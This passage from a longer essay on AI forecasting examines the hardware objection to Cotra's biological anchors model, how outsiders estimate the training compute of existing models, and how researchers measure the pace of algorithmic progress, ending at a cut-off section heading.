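nostalgebraist objected that the model is mostly a restatement of Moore's law, here meaning the steady improvement in how much computation a dollar buys. If computers keep improving for long enough, somebody will eventually be able to afford almost any amount of compute, even enough to rerun evolution. On this view the biological anchors do little work, and the result depends on a hardware forecast by somebody who isn't a hardware expert.

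He supported this by varying the limit on hardware progress. With Cotra's forecast, in which a dollar eventually buys about ten million times as much computation as in 2020, the model gives a 78% chance of transformative AI by 2100. The chance falls to 52% if the improvement stops at a factor of about 860, and to 34% if there is no improvement.

These numbers support a weaker conclusion than his. Seven orders of magnitude of hardware progress add 44 percentage points, or about six points per order of magnitude. One would expect this when the requirement is spread over about twenty orders of magnitude. An equal gain in spending or algorithms would have a similar effect, and those two account for the 34% that remains without any hardware progress.

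In a different reply, Alexander accepted that the forecast depends on Moore's law holding until the compute is affordable, but saw this as one background assumption among many, like the assumption that no meteor hits the Earth first. Given that assumption, he thought the model was still useful for estimating the date. The comparison is a little too generous, since a meteor strike is very unlikely and many engineers in 2020 expected hardware progress to slow.

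How much hardware matters also depends on the date. In the simplified calculation for 2050, the chance is 52%. It falls to 25% if the price of compute stays at its 2025 level, to 28% if spending stays at $1 billion, and to about 34% if algorithms stay at their 2025 level. Hardware has the largest effect, but not by much, so Cotra's median of 2052 depends on all three.

The objection is much stronger after 2050, because most of the paths have reached their ceilings by then and spending grows only as fast as the economy. Affordable compute rises by another four orders of magnitude by 2100, and cheaper hardware accounts for about 3.4 of them. Nearly all of the increase in probability in the second half of the century therefore does come from Moore's law.

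nostalgebraist added, almost in passing, that the 34% wasn't safe either, because it relied on a forecast of algorithmic progress that Cotra had based mainly on one paper about image classifiers. Alexander's verdict in 2026 was that this side remark had identified the input that mattered most.

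## Measuring the training compute of models that already exist

Forecasters need to know how much compute existing models took to train, both to measure how fast algorithms improve and to check projected requirements against real systems. The leading developers rarely publish this information, so most of the figures in use are outsiders' estimates. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* takes its figures from an Epoch AI database of more than 3,700 models. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that had probably taken at least 1e25 FLOP to train. Only nine of them had high-precision estimates, and eight had no numerical estimate. None of the nine models with high-precision estimates came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

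### From published figures to benchmark scores

The best evidence of a model's training compute is a figure from its developer. Inflection AI, for example, gave 1.0e25 FLOP in its announcement of Inflection-2. The unit still needs checking, because some developers count a multiplication and an addition together as one operation. Epoch AI's methods guide, *Estimation*, counts them as two.

Inflection said only that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's training compute, and OpenAI hasn't published how much GPT-4 used. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's compute at 2.1e25 FLOP, which would put Inflection-2.5 at 8.4e24 FLOP. Epoch AI recorded 1.0e25 FLOP instead, because it assumed that Inflection-2.5, which scored better than Inflection-2, had used at least as much compute as Inflection-2.

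If the developer publishes the number of parameters and training tokens, outsiders can estimate the number of operations, usually with the rule of 6 per parameter per token. The rule overestimates when some parameters are used in little arithmetic. Epoch AI works through the calculation for the original transformer, the 2017 translation model whose design most language models still follow. Adding up the operations layer by layer gives 7.0e18 FLOP. The rule gives 9.5e18, about a third more, because 6.2e7 of the model's 2.1e8 parameters are in tables that the computer looks up without multiplying. These tables are a much smaller share of a large model, so the error is smaller there.

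Without those details, the next option is to work from the hardware:

training compute = chips × training time × peak speed of a chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves. It is typically 30% to 50% in large runs, because chips spend a lot of time waiting for data from memory and from one another. OpenAI wrote that the largest version of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, took roughly 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip. A V100 can perform 1.25e14 operations per second, so at 30% utilisation the total is

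2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25e14 × 0.3 ≈ 8.1e21 FLOP

The 30% utilisation rate is an assumption, and 50% would give 1.35e22 FLOP. Epoch AI also had to assume that OpenAI used 16-bit numbers, which a V100 processes faster than 32-bit ones. For another model, MedBERT, uncertainty about the number format alone could change the estimate by a factor of four. When Epoch AI studied the growth of training compute, it had utilisation figures for only 22 models.

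Training compute can also be estimated from cost instead of hardware details, but the estimate is rougher. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI estimated from this that training used between 1.1e25 and 1.0e26 FLOP.

When even the cost is unknown, researchers can still estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. Epoch AI uses models with known compute to fit an S-shaped curve for each benchmark, showing how scores rise with training compute. It then finds the compute that matches the model's score on each curve and takes the median of these estimates.

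Epoch AI sorts its estimates into three grades, each with a 90% interval. A "confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. The top of the speculative interval is therefore almost a thousand times the bottom.

### Llama 3.1 by two methods

Meta published the parameter count (405 billion) and the number of training tokens (about 15.6 trillion) for Llama 3.1 405B, so its training compute can be calculated as 6 × 4.05e11 × 1.56e13, or 3.8e25 FLOP. Epoch AI tested the benchmark method by hiding this figure and estimating it from the model's scores. The estimate was 2.6e25 FLOP, about a third too low. When Epoch AI hid the smaller Llama 3 models as well, the estimate rose to 4.6e25 FLOP, about a fifth too high. The same scores can therefore give quite different estimates depending on which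 other models are used to fit the curve.

| Model | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate from benchmarks (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0e24 | 4.6e24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0e24 | 3.4e24 | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9e24 | 1.5e25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8e25 | 2.6e25 | 1.5 times too low |

Across all the tests, the average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. That is good for such an indirect method, but the tests used open models, and the method is mostly needed for closed models, which may differ.

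The large error for DeepSeek-V2 probably arose because its developer's methods were unusually efficient. A model trained with such methods can score as well as others that took several times as much compute, so the curve overestimates the compute it used. The curve also overestimates compute for newer models in general as algorithms improve. Epoch AI declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's training compute this way because the result would probably be too high. It also doesn't use the method for reasoning models such as o1, which get part of their performance from extra computation when they answer.

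### What one total leaves out

Until recently, counting only pretraining made little difference to estimates of a model's total training compute. According to Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's *AI Policy Perspectives*, pretraining accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute when European legislators drafted the EU AI Act, so leaving out the rest would have made the total at most about 10% too low.

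Reasoning models changed this because they go through a long stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Epoch AI guesses that this stage took less than 10% as much compute for o1 as the pretraining of GPT-4o, the model OpenAI probably started from. Yet the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose from 48% to 77%, though some of the gain came from generating longer reasoning before each answer. The compute used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. At those rates, it would go from 10% of pretraining compute to matching it in four to seven months. Its growth would then have to slow, because a stage that takes most of the compute budget can't grow much faster than the budget.

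If reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, counting only pretraining understates the total by a factor of two. Suppose a 2023 model used 2e25 FLOP, nearly all of it for pretraining, and a 2026 model used 4e25 for pretraining and another 4e25 for reinforcement learning. Training compute has grown fourfold, but the pretraining figures show only a doubling. Anyone who uses those figures to explain why the newer model is so much better will attribute the gains from the uncounted compute to better algorithms.

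Adding the stages together gives a complete total, and Epoch AI calculates its totals this way. But a FLOP of reinforcement learning may add much more ability than a FLOP of pretraining, or much less, so two models with equal totals can differ greatly in ability. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on an index that Anthropic compiles from many benchmarks, and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text, the pretraining task. These figures come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on data that Anthropic released.

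A model's total can leave out some of the compute behind it. DistilBERT, an early product of distillation, kept 97% of the ability of the larger model BERT and took 3% of the compute to train. A researcher who counts only DistilBERT's own training run will record a thirtyfold gain in efficiency, but this method required training BERT first. Generating synthetic data, meaning text that one model writes to train another, also takes compute. For Microsoft's phi-4, it took about 25% as much as pretraining, which Epoch AI considers an extreme case. Epoch AI's totals leave out this compute, along with the compute for reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning.

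The total also excludes experiments and failed runs. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At the two mid-2020s prices given earlier, 7e17 and 3.8e18 FLOP per dollar, a training run of 1e26 FLOP would cost between $26 million and $143 million, or at most about 1.5% of that spending. Much of the rest presumably goes on serving customers, but a company could spend many times the cost of its final run on research without changing the model's total.

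### Anthropic's disclosure

In December 2026 Anthropic gave outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates of its models' training compute. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) is mainly about pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 1e26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports his explanation that algorithms have improved so quickly that training compute no longer indicates much about what a model can do.

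The word "most" allows for exceptions. Claude models range in size from Haiku and Sonnet up to Opus and Fable, and a count of models weights them all equally. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov guessed that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were below 1e26 and that the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, were above it. Kaplan's statement also covers only released models, so it excludes Anthropic's strongest model at the time, an unreleased one from November.

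backslashN reports a clarification from Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, that the figure includes reinforcement learning and the rest of post-training. This matters a lot because a limit on pretraining alone would reveal little about the total training compute of a 2026 model. None of the reports says that the figure includes generating synthetic data or training a larger model that a smaller one learned from. Nesov suggests that Opus 4.8 may owe something to distillation from a Mythos model. If so, Opus 4.8 could have used less than 1e26 FLOP and still depend on a training run that used well over that amount.

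Nesov's own estimate, for example, was too high. He had put the first training run of the Opus 4 models at 3e26 FLOP, partly by working back from Anthropic's prices for using them. After the disclosure, he thought a quarter of that was more likely. He halved the estimate once by assuming 25,000 chips' worth of compute instead of 50,000, and again by assuming 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones, because the chips perform half as many operations per second at the higher precision. A FLOP count treats both kinds of operation as equal, so this second part of his error was unrelated to how much hardware Anthropic used.

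Epoch AI had estimated 1.5e26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model that Kaplan's statement doesn't cover. It reasoned that Opus 4 was bigger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and might be on the same scale as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. The speculative grade's factor of 31 gives a range of 5e24 to 5e27, so a true figure below 1e26 could still be consistent with the estimate. But if public estimates have typically been too high, averaging over many models won't remove that bias.

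That is plausible, because outsiders often assume that a better model from a richer company took more compute. If algorithms are improving quickly, this assumption is least accurate for the newest and best models. Anthropic knows the true figures, so its statement deserves more weight than any outside estimate, though it gave only a ceiling. According to 机器之心, McCandlish said that many of the models took far less than 1e26, but there is still no exact number to enter in a database for any of them.

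### How an error in compute becomes an error in progress

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to find an older and a newer model with the same ability and divide the older one's training compute by the newer one's. Suppose a 2023 model took 2.7e25 FLOP to train and a 2026 model reached the same score with 1e24. Algorithms would then have become 27 times as efficient in three years, which is a factor of 3, or a 200% increase, per year.

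Now suppose that outsiders estimate the 2026 model at 1e25 FLOP, ten times too high. The gain shrinks to 2.7, or only 39% a year, and the time it takes for the requirement to halve goes from under 8 months to about 25. In general, if the newer model's compute is too high by a factor of *k* and the models are *T* years apart,

measured yearly factor = true yearly factor ÷ *k*^(1/*T*)

A tenfold error distorts estimates of algorithmic progress less when the comparison covers more years. Over ten years, it would reduce an estimate of 200% a year to 138%, but over a single year it would make algorithms appear to be getting worse.

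Overestimating the older model's compute makes algorithmic progress look too fast, but if both figures are ten times too high, the errors cancel. Errors bias the result when they change over time. Developers published the details of GPT-3 and many other older models, while estimates for recent closed models depend on guesswork, so overestimates probably affect newer models more and make progress look too slow. Leaving out distillation, synthetic data or reinforcement learning makes recent totals too low and progress look too fast. There is no reason to expect these two biases to cancel.

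Training compute estimates based on benchmark scores cannot be used to measure algorithmic progress. They give the compute that a model with older algorithms would have needed to reach the same score. Comparing that figure with the compute of an older model of equal ability gives a ratio of about 1, however much the algorithms have improved. Epoch AI therefore labels these estimates so that researchers can exclude them.

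The same problem affects studies that fit a trend to many models. Epoch AI found that the training compute of leading models grew about 4.2-fold a year. If the estimates had gone from accurate to ten times too high over three years, true growth in that period would have been only about twofold a year. The models' performance would be the same, so algorithms would have to account for the difference, and their yearly gain would be 2.15 times as large as the study found. The effective compute of the latest models would also be the same, but forecasts for later years would change, because spending on chips and progress in algorithms can slow down at different times.

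## Measuring how fast better algorithms lower the requirement

If we plot AI models' capabilities against their training compute on a logarithmic scale, we get a rising curve. Better algorithms shift the curve to the left, because a model needs less compute to reach the same capability. In a 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho defines the efficiency gain as the size of this shift. If a capability that took 1e24 FLOP now takes 1e23, the curve has shifted by one order of magnitude.

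Algorithmic progress determines how fast the training compute requirement falls. If efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year, the requirement halves every 12 × ln 2 / ln *g* months. At 3× a year, the halving time is 7.6 months, and at 10× it is 3.6 months.

Researchers can't observe the quality of algorithms directly, so they measure how much models improved, subtract the part that extra compute explains and credit the rest to algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure technological progress, which they take to be the growth in output that extra workers and machines don't explain. The remainder also includes the effects of anything else that changed, and training data changed a great deal. Beren Millidge therefore argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that calling the remainder "algorithmic progress" is misleading.

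A single rate also makes sense only if the whole curve shifts by the same amount. If the new curve is steeper than the old one, large training runs gain more than small ones.

### From image classifiers to language models

Hernandez and Brown, whose 2020 study was Cotra's main source, measured how much less compute later models needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. By 2019 the compute required had fallen 44-fold. It had halved about every 16 months, which means efficiency improved 1.7× a year. The method needs few assumptions, but it tracks one narrow task at a level of accuracy that researchers had long since passed. A later study of image classification, cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), found a halving time of 9 months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months.

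The standard estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model of how well 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text, given each one's size, training data and date. They found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of about 2.7× a year, which later authors usually round to 3×, and roughly 22,000× over the period.

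Compute rose over time, so it is hard to separate the effects of compute and time on model performance. The fit also assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given date. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at MIT, objected that this assumption could bias the result badly in either direction. In the review for Epoch AI, Ho concedes that the true rate might be up to nine times slower and uses updated data to give a wider interval of 1.5× to 64× a year.

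### Joining many benchmarks into one scale

Another drawback of measuring how well models predict text, Kaplan points out, is that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Benchmark scores do, but most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so no single one covers a long period.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They gave each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and chose the values that best reproduced 1,324 known scores with the formula

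score = σ(*s* × (ability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, and *s* sets how sharply scores rise on that benchmark. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Many models had scores on both easy and hard benchmarks, so the scale can compare old and new models that share no useful test.

To get from ability to algorithmic progress, they assumed that

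ability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

where *k* is how much ability a model gains from extra compute and *b* is the quality of its algorithms and data. Estimating *k* requires models of different sizes that share a recipe. They had three such families, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each, and the average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly gain in efficiency is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×.

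Because *k* is in the exponent, small errors in it have large effects. LLaMA 2 alone gives a *k* of 0.20 and a gain of 4× a year, while LLaMA 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20×. Including statistical uncertainty, the range is 1× to 50×. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no good reason to drop it. They also had too little data to test whether *k* had changed, so for their 6× estimate they assumed that the curve shifts without getting steeper.

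### Taking the innovations out again

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested which innovations had produced the 22,000× gain. They took a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters, undid one design change at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most changes had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. For example, a newer way of representing word order made training 44% more efficient, and a newer activation function, one of the simple operations inside the network, made it 17% more efficient.

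The gains also didn't multiply. Undoing four changes separately implied a combined gain of 3.55×, but undoing all four at once reduced efficiency by a factor of only 1.33. The older components seem to have worked better with one another than with modern ones.

At this small scale, the modern transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network most language models used before transformers. Even with generous allowances for improvements the experiments didn't cover, such as better data, the total efficiency gain stayed below 100×.

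They found much of the missing progress by training both kinds of network at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly poor level of text prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The transformer improves faster as compute increases, so its advantage grows with the size of the training run. If the trend is extended to 1.3e22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023, the change from LSTMs to early transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. The improved data rule of 2022 contributes a further factor of 3.7 and everything else a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a total reduction of about 3,400×, or 2.1× a year since 2012.

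This result depends on a long extrapolation. The LSTM experiments went up to only about 1e17 FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the scale of interest, and the final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips. If the difference in steepness is a quarter smaller or larger than measured, the total could be as low as 485× or as high as about 36,000×. The finding that transformers gain more at larger scales is better supported than any particular total.

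### The same innovation at two scales

The 2022 data rule shows that one innovation can save very different amounts of compute depending on the size of the training run. The 2020 rule it replaced was to spend most extra compute on a larger model and relatively little on more text. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for how much compute a developer saves by switching to the newer rule. The table applies it to a small and a large training run.

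| | 1e20 FLOP | 1e25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters under the 2020 rule | 1.4 billion | 6.4 trillion |
| Training tokens under the 2020 rule | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 8 | 0.04 |
| Compute for an equally good model under the 2022 rule | 8.2e19 | 2.2e23 |
| Saving | 1.2× | 46× |

At 1e20 FLOP the old rule gives a reasonable balance between model size and data. At 1e25 it gives an enormous model with far too little to read, and almost all of the avoidable error comes from the shortage of data. The innovation is the same in both columns. If a researcher measured its value at 1e20 FLOP in one year and at 1e25 some years later, it would look as though algorithms had improved a further 38-fold in between. (The 46× is hypothetical, since it is unclear which developers ever followed the old rule, and it applies only to one who kept following it at that scale.)

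The measured rate also depends on which older algorithm serves as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, for a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, the efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while the advantage over ordinary transformers stays at 2×. Measured progress is therefore zero when ordinary transformers are the baseline. The 2× figure may be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that puts the advantage of mixture of experts at 7× for 1e22 FLOP and another that puts it at 20× for 1e20 FLOP. In both studies, the advantage grows with compute.

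The formula *R*(*t*) = *R*(2020) / *E*(*t*) applies the same efficiency gain to every requirement. If gains depend on scale, *E* has to depend on the amount of compute as well as the year. Taken literally, the formula for the data rule gives an efficiency gain of almost four million times at 1e35 FLOP, Cotra's combined median.

Dividing her median by that figure would be wrong because it would count some progress twice. A requirement "with 2020 algorithms" already allows the experts of 2020 a few years of experiments, and anyone training at that scale would soon have noticed that their models were trained on too little data. Some of the progress measured since 2020 consists of such discoveries, so the 2020 requirement already includes it.

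### Catching up is faster than moving ahead

The highest rates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher set a series of thresholds on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each threshold, Scher found the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through those records from 2023 to 2025. The median gain across thresholds was 16× a year, and an average weighted toward the thresholds with better data was about 60×.

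Estimates from individual thresholds ranged from 2× to 30,000× a year. Extreme values appear when the first model to reach a level used far more compute than it needed. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Epoch AI notes that this rate, continued for twelve months, would be a gain of 5^12, or more than 200 million times.

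One critic suspected that two compute-heavy models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, explained most of the result. When Scher removed both, the average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The high rate therefore doesn't depend on those two models, but the median is the safer number. Scher's estimate for catching up was 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

Matching an existing model's abilities is easier than reaching them first, because competitors know that it can be done and may be able to copy the methods or distil the existing model. Progress at the frontier is also harder to measure, because measuring it requires knowing how much compute today's best model would have taken with older algorithms, and nobody has done that training run.

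Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, show how much this distinction matters in a single dataset. They studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They estimated how much of each score came from compute, progress shared by all developers, the particular developer and the individual model.

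Shared algorithmic progress between the first and last of the three periods was equivalent to a 7.5× increase in compute. The midpoints of those periods are about 20 months apart, so this is roughly 3.4× a year. The least compute any major developer used to reach a fairly low score fell 50-fold, or almost 8,000-fold if small developers are included. Spread over two years, those are gains of about 7× and 90× a year.

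The larger numbers are for record-holding models rather than typical ones. Mertens and colleagues found that, even after allowing for date and developer, models near the top of the efficiency range used compute about 41 times as effectively as those near the bottom. With that much variation, some of the records will belong to models that specialised in the kind of question tested, or whose compute was underestimated.

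At the frontier, they found almost the reverse. The compute behind the top-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold, and compute accounted for 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models. But their data end in March 2025, when developers had only begun to use large amounts of compute to train models to reason.

### How much of it is better data

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran experiments to separate the effect of better data from that of better model design. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a representative model recipe and a public collection of training text. They then trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 1e19 FLOP. On a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, the newer data was equivalent to using 12× as much compute, and the newer recipes to using 3.7× as much.

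Together, though, the newest recipe and data gave a gain of only 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, compared with the 44× obtained by multiplying their separate gains. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent because adding separate effects for recipe and data explains 88% of the variation in scores. Even if the effects on scores are mostly independent, the combined gain in compute may still differ greatly from the product of the separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar discrepancy when they undid several design changes at once.

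The 1.57× figure is probably too low for large models. Many design changes mainly keep big training runs stable or make it practical to give a model very long texts, and small experiments can't measure these benefits. Patel and Han also left out synthetic data and material written by paid experts. But the advantage of carefully filtered text may shrink with scale. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped small training runs but became harmful with enough compute.

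In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes the most detailed case that people overstate the exponential improvement in algorithms. He argues that, apart from the transformer and the corrected data rule, changes to the core learning algorithm have been worth less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. On this view, the 8-month halving time mostly reflects the transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs as training runs got larger, rather than a steady supply of new ideas.

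Byrnes also doubts the guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that algorithms improve about 4× a year, and suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the extra communication between them lowers utilisation from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then restore it to 60%. The company might call this a 1.5× improvement in algorithms, but an outsider would see only more compute at the same utilisation. Multiplying that increase in compute by the company's 1.5× would count the gain twice.

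As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 and costs $73 to train. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, so the cost fell about 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes guesses that 6× came from cheaper hardware, 2.5× from using the hardware better, 5× from learning algorithms and 8× from data. Only the last two reduce the number of operations, and together they come to 40×, or 1.7× a year. Hernandez and Brown found the same rate for image classifiers, although the 40× depends on Byrnes's guess.

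In reply to Byrnes, one commenter listed fifteen methods that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, including a training method called Muon that might give a 2× improvement by itself. A member of Gundlach's team answered that the team had set out to explain progress only up to 2023 and considered several of the later methods important.

The same commenter noted that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, matched the scores of two open model families from 2023 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute. Byrnes replied that Gopher had trained on about twenty times as much text from books. Whatever the reason, Gopher's advantage over newer models is evidence of differences between developers rather than of how fast algorithms improve.

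If a small model trained with reinforcement learning or similar methods matches a large one trained without them, the compute needed for that ability has fallen, and benchmarks can measure by how much. This is a stronger objection to Byrnes, who sets these methods aside as changes that can't really be expressed as efficiency.

Byrnes seems right that the core learning algorithm has improved much more slowly than the headline rates. But for a compute requirement, it doesn't matter whether the saving comes from a better optimiser, better textbooks or better reinforcement learning, as long as the developer of the target system will have that improvement too.

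### Comparing the estimates

| Source | Period | What the rate describes | Gain per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | Image classifiers that match AlexNet | 1.7× | 16 months |
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | 2012–2023 | Text prediction | 2.7× | 8 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Text prediction, extrapolated to 1.3e22 FLOP | 2.1× | 11 months |
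| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Easy benchmarks, up to 1e19 FLOP | 1.6× | 18 months |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2022–2025 | MMLU-Pro, progress shared by all developers | 3.4× | 7 months |
| Ho and colleagues | up to 2025 | Many benchmarks, most capable models | 6× | 5 months |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Least compute for a score already reached | 16× to 60× | 2 to 3 months |

Much of the disagreement arises because these are different quantities. The lowest rates come from image classifiers and from small language models on easy tests. The highest comes from recent record holders, which could learn from stronger models and were often trained in reasoning. Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew to be distilled, while Scher included them. Including them makes sense when estimating the compute needed to catch up, since the larger models will exist anyway.

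Even the slowest rate in the table is faster than any Cotra assumed. In the review for Epoch AI, Ho's best guess for all stages of training combined is 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. Over a decade, a requirement falls by three orders of magnitude at 2× a year and by ten orders of magnitude at 10× a year.

### From today's tasks to a system nobody has trained

The developer of the first transformative model couldn't distil it from a stronger one, so catch-up rates overstate how fast better algorithms would lower its compute requirement. They are more useful for estimating how soon other developers could afford to follow.

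Benchmarks may also exaggerate progress, which is one reason Cotra lengthened her halving times. Developers can train for what the tests measure, and newer benchmarks cover skills, such as using software tools, that nobody was trying to teach the older models. Ho thinks the effect on recent estimates is real but modest, since models that do well on benchmarks usually improve at other things too.

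Rates based on text prediction have the opposite problem, because they miss reinforcement learning altogether. Ho and a colleague estimated that early reasoning models improved results on science and mathematics benchmarks about as much as a tenfold increase in compute would. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability and attributed it to reasoning models.

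A tenfold gain within a year or two raises any rate measured over that period, but whether it belongs in a forecast depends on how often such gains occur. There have been perhaps two changes of this size since 2012, the transformer and reasoning, which is too few to estimate a frequency. A forecaster who projects a rate measured in 2024 and 2025 over several decades assumes that developers will keep finding something as valuable as reasoning every few years.

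For a new kind of system, a rate of 2× to 6× a year seems easier to defend than Ho's 10×. The lower end is close to the rate supported by the experiments on text prediction, and the upper end is the benchmark estimate that leaves out most distillation. Either figure could be wrong for abilities that current benchmarks don't test, such as learning a job over several months.

### Whether the rate can last

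If the large gains from newer algorithms depend on larger training runs, measured progress will slow when compute stops growing. Forethought estimates the size of this effect using figures from an earlier version of the Gundlach study. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, but it would have risen only 155-fold if training runs had stayed at 1e18 FLOP. At that fixed size, the compute requirement would have halved about every 13 months instead of about every 7, and most of the remaining gain would have come from the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

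Researchers also need compute for experiments. Ho quotes one of the people who trained GPT-4.5 as saying that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale, so a company with a fixed amount of hardware would find fewer that work. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this by making algorithmic progress depend on investment in compute. Slower growth in compute then delays advanced AI both by making training runs smaller and by slowing algorithmic progress. A forecast that slows the growth of compute but keeps the halving time fixed leaves out the delay from slower algorithmic progress.

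The dependence may be weaker than this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that developers may have found algorithms that favour large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. With a fixed compute budget, they might look for methods that get more out of small runs, as university researchers already do. Ho adds that AI abilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and that better data explains this more easily than algorithms that need larger runs.

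Forethought points out that scale dependence can also cause past progress to understate future gains. If each new level of compute makes new methods worthwhile, training runs of 1e32 FLOP could reveal improvements that nobody can detect today.

AI systems could sustain or raise this rate by doing more of the research. AP (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That report was based on *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR had unusual access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR describes its uncertainty as significant.

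Speeding up research work doesn't speed up algorithmic progress by the same amount. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post from about April 2026, estimates that AI tools made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the labour, and experiments still take the same amount of compute. Data work may be easier to speed up. Patel and Han report a remark by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that many past improvements in training data are the kind that automated researchers could find just by testing one dataset after another.

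Whether such a speed-up would sustain itself depends on how much progress additional research produces. In the standard model, if doubling the total research done so far more than doubles efficiency, AI systems doing the research would improve their successors faster and faster, even with a fixed amount of hardware. If efficiency less than doubles, the speed-up fades. Published estimates fall both above and below this threshold.

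Ho identifies two errors in those estimates, with opposite effects. Many assume progress of 3× a year, and using 10× instead would make self-sustaining growth look more likely. But they also credit researchers with gains that came from running a few existing ideas at larger scale, and correcting for that would make it look less likely. Ho leans towards thinking that compute is a serious bottleneck, but says it might not be one for improving data or reinforcement learning tasks.

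## Estimating the requirement without biology

Algorithmic progress lowers the training compute requirement over time, but forecasters have to estimate the starting requirement separately. Cotra bases it on brains, genomes and evolution. Other forecasters start from how well models predict text, what share of human work AI could do, or how long a task AI can complete. Two of the best-known models still rely on biology, because they take their requirement from Cotra and add economics to it.

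### From prediction error to convincing text

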